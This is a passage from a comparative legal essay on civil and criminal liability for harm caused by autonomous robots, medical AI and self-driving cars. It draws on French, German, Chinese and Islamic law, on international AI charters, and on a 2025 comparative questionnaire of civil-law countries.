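A French statute of March 2002 set up a public office to compensate victims of serious medical accidents when nobody is liable. The health insurance system provides most of its money. The harm must come directly from an act of prevention, diagnosis or care and be abnormal given the patient's condition and its likely course. It must also be serious, which usually means permanent impairment above 24% or at least six months off work. A regional commission examines the claim free of charge. If it finds a doctor, hospital or manufacturer liable, that party's insurer makes the compensation offer.

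This would help some patients harmed by medical AI. Suppose a system reports a tumour that is not there, a surgeon taking due care removes healthy tissue, and the patient is left 30% impaired. The operation caused damage that a healthy person would not otherwise have suffered, so the office would probably pay if nobody was liable. A patient whose tumour the system missed would probably get nothing, because the disease caused the damage.

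The scheme does not cover the pedestrian. A public fund could cover robot accidents, but taxpayers would then pay for the operator's accidents.

### Proposals for an AI fund

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots proposed compulsory insurance and a fund for cases that insurance did not cover. It left open whether there should be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, and whether contributors should pay once, when the robot reached the market, or throughout its life. Periodic payments suit learning systems better, because nobody knows a robot's accident record on the day of sale. In 2020 the Parliament again proposed compulsory insurance, this time for operators of high-risk AI, but it opposed a publicly funded EU scheme to fill the gaps.

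Majidi and Gholami (2026), in *Civil Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Iranian Law*, propose a similar scheme for Iran, in which producers and users would be jointly liable without fault, backed by compulsory insurance and a common risk fund. Abdou's plan for the Emirates also ends with a fund that operators finance. Omoola considers a different arrangement, in which legislators would protect careful makers of self-driving cars from lawsuits while the technology matures, and a takaful fund would compensate the people the cars injure. Users would have to buy separate takaful cover with the car.

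The idea these plans share is easiest to defend for pavement robots, because every operator profits from the public's tolerance of them and nobody can predict whose robot will swerve. A pool of operators would pay the pedestrian the 40,000 without a dispute over the program, and a firm too small to survive one bad accident could still afford its contribution.

### Whether firms would behave like relatives

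The old group had a reason to prevent accidents. Al-Marghinani, a twelfth-century Hanafi jurist, argued that a man grows careless because he has helpers to rely on, so the helpers are at fault for not watching him. Relatives could watch him because they lived with him, and they could shame him if he cost them money a second time.

Rival delivery firms don't see each other's maintenance logs and may welcome a competitor's bad publicity. They also have less reason to take precautions once they share the cost of accidents. An operator that pays for its own accidents gains by fitting a sensor that costs 15,000 a year and prevents injuries costing 20,000. In a pool of 20 firms with equal contributions, the same sensor lowers the operator's contribution by only 1,000, so the operator leaves it out. If all 20 firms do the same, the pool pays 400,000 a year for injuries that 300,000 spent on sensors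 would have prevented.

The pool can correct this by basing each firm's charge on its own accident record. To make the sensor worth buying, it would have to charge each operator about three-quarters of the cost of its own accidents and spread only the rest among all members. Victims would still be sure of payment. Shipowners have run similar mutual clubs since the nineteenth century. The clubs inspect members' ships and can turn an owner away. A robot pool could do the same if legislators made membership a condition of the operating permit and gave the pool access to the robots' logs.

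The objection that firms are not kin is fair but not decisive, because inspections and prices can replace much of the restraint that relatives exercised. They cannot replace the sense of obligation that Afridi describes. In a pool with neither restraint nor that sense of obligation, careful firms pay for the harm that careless firms cause.

### The missed tumour

In the diagnosis case the patient has no clear defendant. The doctor was careful, the software may not be a thing in anyone's custody, and it may miss some cases even when working normally. Muslim jurists have long held that a doctor must take care but does not guarantee a cure. Hanafi writers treated a doctor's promise of a safe outcome as void because no doctor could keep it.

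*Tanggungjawab Perubatan dalam Pembedahan yang Dibantu Robot Menurut Perspektif Etika Islam* (Yunos, Wan Saifuddin and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for robot-assisted surgery among the people involved. This division would fit a diagnostic system fairly well.

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Doctor | using the system without skill or a licence, entering wrong data, ignoring a fault |
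| Hospital | poor training, maintenance or supervision; inaccurate data; exaggerated advertising |
| Manufacturer | defective design; missing warnings, training or technical support |
| Maintenance engineer | his employer answers for his errors |

*Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), a book chapter, extends accountability beyond the doctor, who traditionally answered alone, to the medical team, the licensing institution and the developer.

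These shares all assume that somebody was at fault. Yunos and colleagues found four opinions on who pays when the error is the robot's alone. The first is that nobody pays, because the error is like harm by a stray animal or a natural disaster. The second is that the manufacturer and sellers are strictly liable. The third is that the owner pays, because whoever takes the profit bears the risk. The fourth is that the robot should have its own bank account and be sold if the money runs out. Yunos and colleagues dismiss the account as impractical, because its money comes from the owner anyway.

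They would make the manufacturer and the owner, normally the hospital, jointly liable without fault, so the patient could claim the whole 40,000 from either. A salaried doctor would pay nothing unless careless. They compare the insurers behind this arrangement to the *'aqila* and justify it by public interest rather than any classical text. However, while a surgical robot that cuts the wrong vessel has plainly made an error, this is less clear for a program that misses a tumour.

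The fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist Ibn al-Qayyim discussed a closer case, in which a skilled doctor makes an honest mistake of judgment and prescribes a medicine that kills the patient. He derived two possible answers from his school, that the treasury pays or that the doctor's *'aqila* does. Either would compensate the family and spare the doctor. Extending these answers to a doctor who relies on a false all-clear needs an argument that he does not supply, because that doctor only fails to stop the tumour, whereas the medicine killed the patient.

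A fund could cover every missed tumour, whether a person or a program read the scan. Suppose again that doctors alone miss 100 tumours in 1,000 and the system misses 50, and that there are 1,000 tumours in every 100,000 scans. If the fund pays 40,000 for each miss, it costs 40 a scan with doctors alone and 20 with the system. If hospitals contribute according to their misses, those that use the system will pay less into the fund.

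Such a levy would also give hospitals a reason to maintain their doctors' skills. Farhan cites a Polish study of more than 1,400 colonoscopies in which experienced doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points after AI tools came into use. A patient harmed by such a decline would find it hard to prove that any one doctor was careless.

The fund would need experts to decide whether the tumour was visible on the scan and what earlier treatment would have changed. French courts handle the second question by compensating the lost chance. If the delay cut a patient's chance of recovery from 80% to 60%, the patient receives 20% of the full loss. Using this method for every missed tumour would cost the fund much less than the figures above, since many patients would have had the same outcome with an earlier diagnosis.

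## Criminal responsibility

A court cannot imprison someone without finding them at fault, although a compensation fund can pay an injured pedestrian without such a finding. Punishment creates a new loss instead of shifting an existing one to someone else, and both civil lawyers and Muslim jurists think only a blameworthy person should suffer it.

### The guilty mind

In civil-law systems the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally or carelessly did something a statute forbids. Carelessness is usually enough only where a statute expressly says so. In Macau, whose codes follow Portuguese models, one paragraph of the road traffic law punishes drunk driving and another extends the offence to drivers who commit it carelessly, as Macau's Court of Second Instance noted in *Criminal Appeal No. 323/2026* (2026).

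Guilt also limits the sentence. In *Criminal Appeal No. 186/2026* (2026), a drunk driver's appeal against a suspended four-month sentence, the same court explained that judges choose a penalty within the statutory range according to the offender's guilt and the need for prevention. Neither measure suits a robot, because it has no guilt to weigh and an engineer can change its behaviour without a trial.

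In fiqh, punishment requires *taklif*, accountability based on reason, maturity and free choice. The Prophet said that the pen which records people's deeds is lifted from a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up and a madman until he recovers his reason. Abdul Majeed, the Al-Azhar scholar who classes robots with inanimate objects, argues that only humans are accountable, because an exception must belong to the same kind as the rule and these three exceptions are all human. The saying is weak support for this conclusion, since nobody at the time had a reason to mention machines.

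The argument that programs lack reason is weaker than it used to be, since some now reason very well. A stronger argument against holding them criminally responsible is that taklif also means answering to God.

### How jurists class a killing

Abdul Majeed sets out the classes that jurists use for human killers before she applies them to machines. The Hanafi school has five:

| Class | Example | Consequence |
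|---|---|---|
| Intentional | stabbing someone with a knife | retaliation |
| Quasi-intentional | a fatal beating with a stick | blood money and expiation |
| Accidental | shooting at game and hitting a person | blood money and expiation |
| Equivalent to accidental | a sleeper rolls onto someone | blood money and expiation |
| Indirect | digging a well on someone else's land | blood money |

Retaliation (*qisas*) for intentional killing entitles the victim's family to have the killer executed, though they can pardon him or accept money instead. In the other classes of homicide, the killer's relatives normally pay the blood money. Expiation (*kaffara*) is a religious duty on the killer himself to free a slave or fast for two consecutive months. A company could pay blood money, but it could not fulfil this duty by fasting.

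The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools generally recognise three classes of homicide. The Malikis generally recognise two, because they usually treat a deliberate blow that kills as intentional even if the attacker did not mean to kill. Jurists infer a killer's intention largely from what he used, since they cannot observe it directly. If someone took over a delivery robot and deliberately rammed an enemy, who fell and died, most schools would call the killing quasi-intentional, because a robot moving at walking pace does not usually kill. They would spare the attacker's life, whereas the Malikis would probably call it murder.

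### The machine as a weapon

In Abdul Majeed's simplest case, a person steers a robot that kills with a sword or knife. That person commits intentional murder and faces retaliation, because the robot has no will of its own. Farhan, in a signed opinion (not a formal fatwa) on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, sums up her view by comparing the machine to a knife in the killer's hand.

The schools disagree about cases where the robot strangles or drowns its victim, or throws him off a mountain. Hanafi jurists require only blood money and expiation, partly because the controller does not kill the victim directly and so resembles a man who digs a well that someone falls into. Abdul Majeed replies that strangling, unlike digging a well, usually kills. She joins the Malikis and Hanbalis in favouring retaliation, partly to deter people from using robots to kill.

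She is less consistent about the controller's role. She treats him as an indirect cause when his robot strangles someone, but as a direct cause when it breaks into a house, or when he uses AI to clone a voice and trick the victim's family out of money. The machine is a tool in all three cases. If the controller is the direct cause throughout, the Hanafis can no longer use the comparison with the well and can object only that strangling involves no blade.

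### The careless controller or passenger

If a technical fault makes the robot fall on and kill someone, against its controller's intention, Abdul Majeed calls the death accidental. The controller is like a hunter who aims at an animal and hits a man. The controller's relatives pay the blood money, and he owes the expiation from his own property.

With self-driving cars, she looks for whoever was careless. If the passengers of two such cars deliberately ignore warnings to take over, and the cars collide and one passenger dies, she would allow retaliation against the survivor because such a crash will probably kill. If both passengers were merely distracted, she considers the death accidental.

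She bases this on rulings about ordinary drivers who collide on purpose, but the comparison is poor. A passenger who ignores a warning because he wants to finish a film does not mean to hit anyone, and the Shafi'i and Hanbali definition of murder she sets out requires intent to harm the victim. A German court would ask whether he had accepted that somebody might die. If he had not, the offence would be negligent homicide, with a maximum of five years in prison.

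### The act nobody foresaw

Jurists disagree most about a machine that kills through a decision nobody made or expected. Abdul Majeed holds the owner of an autonomous robot responsible if he was careless in guarding it, and holds nobody responsible if it starts moving by itself while switched off. She also relies on the rule for an animal with a rider or driver, under which that person's relatives pay blood money for a death, as they would for an accidental killing. Neither rule clearly covers a robot that kills while switched on and well guarded. The victim's family would receive nothing under the first rule and blood money under the second, and nobody would be punished under either.

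Farhan looks at what comes between a person's act and the death. If one man throws a victim from a height and another cuts the victim in two with a sword as he falls, the second man is the killer. A machine, like the whale in Farhan's other example, cannot be blamed, so responsibility goes back to a human. Farhan considers compensation clear on this basis, but he finds punishment "somewhat ambiguous" and thinks that whether it falls on the controller or programmer depends on the facts.

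His hesitation is justified, since the man who threw the whale's victim into the sea meant harm and a careful operator does not. *The Responsibility of the Indirect Cause in Unintentional Acts Leading to Death*, by two scholars from Al-Mustafa University in Qom, concludes that someone who does an inherently lethal thing can be guilty of murder even if the victim dies in a way he did not plan. If that way was neither a natural consequence nor foreseeable, the penalty is reduced to blood money out of caution. So a man who sends a robot to poison his rival may still be guilty of murder if it knocks the rival under a train. A careful operator has done nothing inherently lethal, so there is no guilty act to connect with the death.

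Meshaal (2024), in *Robot Crime and Its Provisions in Islamic Jurisprudence*, another Al-Azhar study, sets out two classical models. A robot that counts as a thing follows the rules on animals, and one that counts as a person follows the rules on slaves. Jurists punished a slave who committed murder because he was an adult with a mind, so the second model has the odd result that the robot itself would have to be the offender. The authorities can switch off a dangerous robot, but like putting down a dangerous dog, this protects the public and is not a punishment.

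### Machines that defend people

Courts may excuse harm that someone does in self-defence or to avoid a greater evil. In *Assessment of Criminal Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Situations*, Abbaszadeh Dibavar, Rajabi Taj Amir and Akhtari (2025) ask what happens when software chooses the harmful act. An automated defence system that selects targets from learned patterns does not intend to defend anyone. Articles 156 and 159 of Iran's penal code assume a human agent, and the paper describes the legislature's response so far as "paralysis".

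They would spread responsibility over three layers and test the idea on a hospital in a long power cut, where a program must give a scarce drug to one of two critically ill patients. The designers answer for the program's criteria, such as chance of survival, age or social usefulness, and for having an ethics committee review them. The hospital and its staff answer for training and for being able to overrule the program. The regulator answers for standards such as backup power. In their view, strict liability is too crude for this because it treats a technical defect the same way as a justified choice.

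These are sensible questions, but the third layer also includes a compensation fund, which has little to do with punishment. The machine's lack of intent matters less than the paper suggests. A homeowner who installs an armed guard robot decides in advance to use force. A court can ask whether that force was necessary and proportionate when the robot fired, as it could with a trap. If the robot shoots a child who came to fetch a ball, the homeowner is to blame for installing a weapon that could not tell a child from an intruder. Somebody also chose the criteria in advance in the power cut case, so neither case is like a swerve that no one expected.

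### The man in the passenger seat

In 2025 a Chinese court heard an easier case. After drinking, a man surnamed Wang switched on his car's driver assistance, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. He had fitted a device that imitated the grip of a hand on the steering wheel, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). The car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that he was sentenced for dangerous driving to a month and 15 days in detention and fined 4,000 yuan (about $580).

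On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court designated this case Guiding Case 271, part of its first set of guiding cases on road crime. Lower courts should refer to the main points of a guiding case when the facts are similar, and a former judge quoted by the Supreme People's Court Monitor calls such cases binding in practice. According to People's Daily, the court held that driver assistance cannot replace the driver. Anyone who switches it on is still performing the driving task, and anyone who uses an illegal accessory to evade its monitoring remains the driver even when sitting in another seat.

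Wang's conviction required no new idea of guilt. Drunk driving is an intentional crime in China, and he chose to drink, set off and use a device to bypass the car's safeguards. The device is good evidence that he knew the car needed a person at the wheel. He was convicted although he hurt nobody, whereas the careful operator of the delivery robot commits no crime despite causing an injury costing 40,000.

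Another of the five cases also depends on an earlier choice. A person who takes a drug knowing that it causes hallucinations and then drives at speed into other cars or pedestrians is treated as acting intentionally.

Courts have continued to rule in the same way. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported a Wuhan case in which a driver set his car to drive him home at 40 to 50 kilometres an hour, then fell asleep at a red light. He had more than 212 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and fined him 3,000 yuan.

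### Cars that need no driver

Both cars had Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed while a person watches the road. The court's reasoning depends on that person still doing the driving. By the same reasoning, a drunk passenger in a car that does all the driving itself would seem to commit no more of a crime than he would in a taxi.

Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) interprets the case more broadly, as keeping humans primarily responsible until cars are fully autonomous. This interpretation is probably too broad, because the court's published summary refers only to driver assistance. The difference matters for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but can prompt a person to take over. China permitted trials of two such models in December 2025. A drunk owner might be unable to respond to the prompt,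 and a court could reasonably base his guilt on setting off drunk.

Pi Yong's *On the Criminal Responsibility of Producers of Self-Driving Cars* is more lenient towards the person in the driver's seat. Pi thinks that someone who fails to take over commits no traffic crime unless a statute specifically provides otherwise, and that the duty to intervene should not be too demanding. Abdul Majeed would allow retaliation, which could mean execution, against a passenger who deliberately ignored the warning and survived a fatal crash, though the same conduct could be no crime on Pi's view.

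China's draft traffic law would make manufacturers and importers answer for violations by self-driving cars, but it does not settle criminal responsibility. A company that blames something else would have to prove it, as the *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* explains. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, told China Youth Daily that pursuing the driver is no longer appropriate when the system is driving. But Zheng Fei, who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone (*China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, 2026) that they do not fully address criminal liability, and that responsibility during the handover between car and person remains unresolved.

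A company held responsible for a violation is not automatically guilty of a crime. In guiding case 269, the police blamed a driver for an accident because he fled, but the court acquitted him. Judges must decide for themselves what caused a crash, and fleeing afterwards did not cause this one. By the same logic, a manufacturer that pays the fine for running a red light would not automatically be guilty if somebody died at that junction. Pi thinks existing offences rarely fit the manufacturer or the user.

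### A defect in the law or the right result

If the delivery robot kills the pedestrian even though the operator, the manufacturer and the software company were all careful, several people may owe money, but nobody goes to prison.

Farhan considers it illogical to have no laws for such deaths and to leave them to judges who may disagree. There are stronger reasons to call this a defect. Without criminal law, managers have less to fear, because their firm can insure against compensation but they cannot insure against prison. Excusing harm that nobody foresaw also gives firms a reason to test their robots less, since less testing means they can foresee less. And when several firms each contribute a small error, all of them may escape criminal liability.

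The opposite view is that the law has reached the right result. If a manager took every reasonable precaution, punishing them does not show other managers anything more they should do. Classical jurists accepted that a person could cause a death without committing a crime. They did not punish a sleeper who rolled onto a child and killed it, and they dealt with the family's loss through blood money. The authorities can also protect the public without a trial. Under article 101 of the Chinese draft, a risk assessment can lead to a ban or a recall.

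This second answer seems right where careful people could not have foreseen the act and the family receives compensation. A firm that did not look for risks was careless, and legislators can punish that conduct directly. Pi proposes a similar rule, under which a manufacturer would commit a crime by refusing, in serious circumstances, to carry out its duty to manage the safety of its cars on the road. The prosecutor would have to prove what the company failed to do, but not that anyone could have predicted the program's decision. The French rules on automated driving also make a manufacturer criminally responsible for a death only if it was at fault.

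Civil law and Islamic jurisprudence still differ when somebody is to blame. For example, a manager might ignore a shopkeeper's complaint about a robot that then kills a pedestrian. A German prosecutor could charge the manager with negligent homicide. A Muslim jurist would probably class the death as accidental or indirect, because the manager did not mean to hurt anyone, so the family would receive blood money but have no right to retaliation. The judge could add a discretionary penalty (*ta'zir*) for leaving a dangerous machine on the street.

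## What international AI rules take from these traditions

Governments have agreed on AI texts meant to apply both in Germany and in countries whose courts award blood money. Most of these texts have a clause on responsibility, but none of them settles who owes the pedestrian 40,000.

### The Riyadh Charter

The Riyadh Charter is the closest thing to a joint statement on AI by Muslim governments. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body based in Rabat, launched it with the Saudi Data and AI Authority at a summit in Riyadh in September 2024. Fifty-three member states approved it unanimously at ICESCO's Executive Council in Tunisia, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). A journal has since published it as *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

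ICESCO (2025) lists seven principles, including "accountability and responsibility", privacy, safety and transparency. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), an account from before the approval, groups the principles differently and gives more detail. It calls for human control over AI and for mechanisms of redress and compensation "for any harm" the technology causes. This wording doesn't mention fault, so it would cover harm caused by a robot whose operator was careful. It also doesn't specify who pays, so a state could satisfy it with strict liability, a public fund, or perhaps just a court that hears the claim.

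The Charter doesn't appear to bind anyone. The 2024 account describes an ethical charter of a "pedagogical and awareness-raising nature", and ICESCO's Council asked member states to support it without asking them to change their laws. The Council originally planned for ICESCO's General Conference to adopt the Charter as well, but accounts of the approval mention only the Council. Since then, ICESCO and the Saudi authority have signed an agreement on joint initiatives and AI skills. Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index* also counts an Islamic World AI Index among the Charter's main results, but neither the agreement nor the index affects what judges in member states do.

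Salim AlMalik, who heads ICESCO, says his organisation wrote the Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics because existing charters ignored the values of the Islamic world. He presented it to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy at the Doha session that produced Resolution 258. ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics a Moral Compass* (2025) reports that senior scholars praised the Charter and that some wanted it included in the session's recommendations.

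ICESCO's 2024 summary, at least, contains little of the fiqh of compensation. It draws on texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the European Commission and others, and on one declaration by a human rights body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Its main novelty is a principle of "truth and authenticity", which concerns knowledge. It also recommends virtues such as wisdom and competence to developers and users. This is advice on how to act well, and a jurist would still want to know who caused the loss directly and whether anyone transgressed.

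The Saudi authority's own national principles hold designers, vendors, owners, others "and the technology itself" ethically responsible and liable, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. Read literally, that makes the robot a debtor, which most of the jurists at Doha rejected. The drafting is probably just loose, since people who write ethics principles often use "liable" to mean little more than "answerable".

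The drafters' professional backgrounds may explain much of what regional AI charters take from these traditions. ALECSO (2025), the Arab League's educational and cultural organisation, published a charter for education, culture and science that refers to both Arab-Islamic culture and UNESCO's principles. It lists 18 national experts from 16 Arab states, most of them from ministries of education or technology and none from a law faculty or a ministry of justice. According to the charter, missing legislation causes problems with accountability. AI statutes are indeed missing, but the Arab civil codes already contain articles on machines that a court could apply now. The Arab Charter on AI Ethics, another regional text from 2025, is by its own description a guidance document.

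### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in November 2021, says that responsibility and liability for what an AI system does should always be traceable to the people or organisations involved in its life cycle, according to their role. It also says that states should not give AI systems legal personality. The majority at Doha took the same position, but French, Chinese and English lawyers would mostly agree too, so it is hard to call it a specifically civil-law or Islamic one.

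The Recommendation's statement that liability can always be traced to someone may mean only that when there is liability, a human or a company bears it. That would make it compatible with the position in China, which adopted the Recommendation with everyone else but whose highest court still made fault the general rule for AI harms in 2026. On this reading, the Recommendation rules out holding the robot itself liable but does not entitle an uncompensated victim, such as the pedestrian, to payment.

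The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. Article 9 requires each of them to "adopt or maintain" measures that ensure accountability for harmful effects on those three things, and "maintain" lets a state keep the law it already has. The article on remedies defers to each state's domestic legal system. The convention applies mainly to public authorities and those acting for them, and lets states choose how to deal with private firms. It might therefore help a patient in a public hospital, but probably not the pedestrian.

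If any legal tradition is visible in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, it is human rights law. The negotiators came from the Council's 46 member states, the EU and eleven other countries, including Japan and the United States but no Arab state. The Council's *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary* (2025), a speech in Seoul, invited all states to join, but an Arab state that joins accepts a text it had no part in writing.

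The vagueness is understandable, since even EU members, which already share a great deal of law, had so little prospect of agreement that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. States have agreed on strict liability before, but for narrow risks. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes airlines compensate injured passengers without proof of fault, up to a limit, and France, China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United States have all joined it. A treaty on pavement robots would be less useful because they don't routinely cross borders as aircraft do. AI agents do cross borders, so I expect any liability treaty to start with them, if one is ever written.

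### Thirty countries and one questionnaire

The answers are in national law, and 2025 brought an unusual chance to compare it across countries. The Association Henri Capitant, a network founded in 1935 for jurists from civil-law countries, sent its national groups a common questionnaire on AI and liability. The association's *73èmes Journées internationales* (2025) records thirty national reports and a three-day meeting in Seoul. Each rapporteur had to resolve five invented scenarios. In one, a system misses a treatable cancer on a scan, much like the diagnosis case, and in another a self-driving car swerves into oncoming traffic.

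Youkang Ko of Seoul National University, who wrote the general report, found that most countries apply their existing law and very few have created new rules. The rapporteurs faced the same two obstacles: proving fault in an opaque system, and proving that the system caused the harm. They discussed strict liability, presumptions of causation and joint liability. André Lucas, who summed up the meeting, ruled out legal personality for AI ("C'est non"). He thought existing law was flexible enough if legislators made a few changes, such as adding a presumption of causation and narrowing the development-risk defence.

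Four of the reports give a sense of the range.

| Country | Existing basis for a claim | What the rapporteur reports or favours |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | fault; defective products | no-fault liability with compulsory insurance |
| Japan | fault; defective products; road traffic; defective structures | fault for most cases; some authors want strict liability for machines in general |
| Morocco | fault; custody of things; defective products | insurance and guarantee funds |
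| Guinea | fault; things; defective products | liability for risk |

South Korea has a general AI statute but no special rules on compensation. Kim (2025), in *Rapport sud-coréen*, describes two bills on AI liability that members of parliament had put forward. Under article 11 of one of them, by Ahn Cheol-soo, a business that breaches its duties on high-risk AI must compensate users for the damage, unless it proves one of these:

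- high-risk AI did not cause the damage;
- it supplied no product or service that used high-risk AI;
- it was not at fault;
- nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time;
- the defect came from following legal standards.

This is presumed fault with additional exemptions from liability, and a careful operator would qualify for the third. The article, as Kim reports it, also protects "users", and a pedestrian hit by a robot is not a user.

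Kim would go further than the bill. He asks how anyone can call a self-driving car's accident negligent if the car is ten times more careful than a human driver. He concludes that liability should not depend on fault, and that insurance premiums will fall as accidents do. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect passers-by to watch out for malfunctioning robots. His position on developers is not quite consistent. In one place he says only the manufacturer is liable for AI built into a product, and in another he says the developer of a physical AI is liable too.

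For cases with several causes, he cites a 1989 Korean Supreme Court decision about diseased seed potatoes. The seed caused about half of a farmer's crop loss, so the seller paid for half. A court could treat a robot's software the same way, provided an expert can estimate its share of the damage.

Association Henri Capitant's *Rapport japonais* (2025) is more accepting of fault-based liability. In Japanese law, negligence means failing to avoid a foreseeable result, and the defendant must normally have been able to foresee the specific harm. In pollution and drug cases, however, some courts and scholars have accepted that foreseeing a danger in general is enough. Applying this approach to AI would greatly help the pedestrian, because the operator knows that some robot will swerve even if it cannot say which. The strict liability rules have gaps. Product liability covers only defects present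 at delivery, so it excludes a bad online update, and a passenger who merely names a destination may not count as the "user" of a self-driving car.

The Association Henri Capitant's *Rapport marocain* (2025) covers Morocco, whose code dates from 1913. Article 88 makes everyone liable for damage caused by things in their custody. Its wording is close to the French, and it lacks Egypt's limit to machines and things needing special care. The report finds no Moroccan judgments on AI. It argues that the old rules have shown no limits so far because there is always a human behind the system. That may be true, but any limits have had no chance to appear because the rules have not yet been applied to AI.

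Beticka's *Rapport guinéen* (2025) reports that Guinea has no AI statute and is not preparing one. She prefers liability for risk because so many people contribute to one system. Guinea's code defines a defective product by the safety people can legitimately expect, as European law does. Strict product liability began in the common law, in American courts in the 1960s, then reached Europe in the directive of 1985 and later the rest of the civil-law world. It has probably spread further than any other rule that applies to AI.

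European regulation may spread in a similar way. Ko expects courts to treat a breach of the EU AI Act's duties as negligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-Related Damages Require Presumption of Causation*. That would fit German law, where breaking a protective statute is itself a civil wrong. In Japan, a breach of administrative rules influences judges but doesn't establish fault.

### Which country's law applies

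The Seoul meeting also included a practical exercise, Association Henri Capitant's *Projet de Cas pratique Capitant sur l'IA* (2024), about an American social network and a student from Burma. Six young researchers each solved it under their own national law, whereas a judge in a real dispute has to choose which law to apply.

In the EU, the Rome II Regulation of 2007 generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the cause was elsewhere. If a firm in Munich ran delivery robots in Cairo from a German server and one of them injured a pedestrian, a German court would apply Egyptian law, and the firm would owe the 40,000 under article 178. If the same accident happened in Munich, the firm would normally owe damages only if it was at fault.

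There is an exception when both sides live in the same country. If the robot hits a tourist from Hamburg instead, and the firm has no branch in Cairo, German law applies and the tourist has to prove fault. So if the same robot hits two people on the same corner, one could get 40,000 and the other nothing.

Egypt's own code applies the law of the place where the event that created the obligation happened. The firm could argue that this event was the command its server sent from Germany. An Egyptian judge would more likely look at the swerve, but the firm's argument is stronger when nothing physical happens. If an AI agent run from Munich deletes a Cairo family's photographs from a server in Dublin, the damage could be in Ireland, where the files were, or in Egypt, where the family is, and the command came from Germany. Under Irish law, which is common law, liability would normally depend on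 carelessness. The result may therefore depend on where a cloud company stored the files, which is a poor basis for deciding a case.

For claims against makers, Rome II first applies the law of the victim's home country, if the product was on sale there. Chinese law also starts with the law of the victim's home but lets the victim choose the law of the maker's main place of business or of the place of harm instead. A developer therefore can't choose which liability law applies to it by choosing where to put its headquarters. It can agree with an operator on who finally bears a loss, but that agreement doesn't remove a third party's claim.

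Contracts are different because the parties can choose the governing law. If the trader and the supplier in the order case did not choose one, the EU's Rome I Regulation would normally apply the seller's law to the sale. But the regulation does not cover whether an agent can bind a principal, which is most of their dispute if a court treats the program as an agent at all.

These differences change what developers build. The sensor discussed earlier costs 15,000 a year and prevents injuries costing 20,000. An operator in Cairo has a reason to fit it, but one in Baghdad, where good precautions are a defence, may not, so the sensor may end up only on the Cairo robots. If the improvement is instead a software change that costs 15,000 once, the Cairo operator pays for it and pedestrians in Baghdad benefit too, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Strict countries can subsidise lenient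 ones this way. However, a firm with an untried program also has a reason to try it first in a country where a careful firm owes nothing.

### What the traditions could add

These traditions appeal to drafters of international rules mainly because victims can recover without proving fault. That is true of French custody liability and mostly true of its Egyptian counterpart, but it isn't the general rule in German, Japanese or Chinese law. Common-law countries also have strict liability, including for defective products. Under a 2018 British statute, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and later recovers from whoever was responsible, which is similar to the French and German traffic schemes. Both civil-law and common-law systems combine fault and strict liability. French law adds a general clause that covers new kinds of machines without new legislation.

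That clause, like the direct and indirect causes of fiqh, also spares legislators from writing a new statute each time. But it can leave the law uncertain for a long time. French courts took 45 years to define custody, and in the meantime people had to litigate each unclear point, which an injured pedestrian with a 40,000 bill can hardly afford to do. A short statute would settle who the custodian of a program is in a year or two, but if parliament can't agree on one, an old article is much better than no rule.

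ICESCO's case for its Charter rests on a different idea, that people accept rules more readily when they come from their own culture. This is plausible for the Emirati and Jordanian articles on harm, which follow the Majalla. It fits Egypt's article 178 and Morocco's article 88 less well, because both came from France. Egyptian lawyers have worked with article 178 since 1949 and probably regard it as Egyptian by now, which suggests that long use matters more than origin. The Moroccan report mentions scholars who prefer a globalised technology law that borrows the best international practice. Nobody seems to have asked the people whom autonomous systems might injure, such as pedestrians, which rules they would accept.

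Maxims are the easiest part of these traditions to share, since nearly every tradition has some version of "do no harm". The Majalla has it in article 19. Article 20 adds that harm should be removed, which a pedestrian injured by an autonomous system would cite against its operator. The operator would answer with article 25, under which one may not remove a harm by inflicting a similar one, and making a careful firm pay compensation does look like moving the loss from one innocent party to another. Maxims like these would suit the preamble of a treaty, but negotiators would still have to write an article specifying who pays.

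### How far to trust the comparison

Most knowledge here comes from scholars reading legal texts. There are very few judgments on AI, and the best known, from Hangzhou, involved a user who had lost nothing. The Seoul reports also rely mostly on texts, and they have other weaknesses. The questionnaire, Ko (2025), in *L'I.A et la responsabilité civile*, asked for an answer to every question, "même brièvement" (even briefly), but the Guinean report leaves all five scenarios blank. Usually only one or two people report for each country, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether they are describing existing law or proposing new law. Kim's pages on insurance are plainly a proposal. Thirty reports from countries with a civil-law tradition cannot show how civil law differs from common law, because there are no common-law reports to compare them with.

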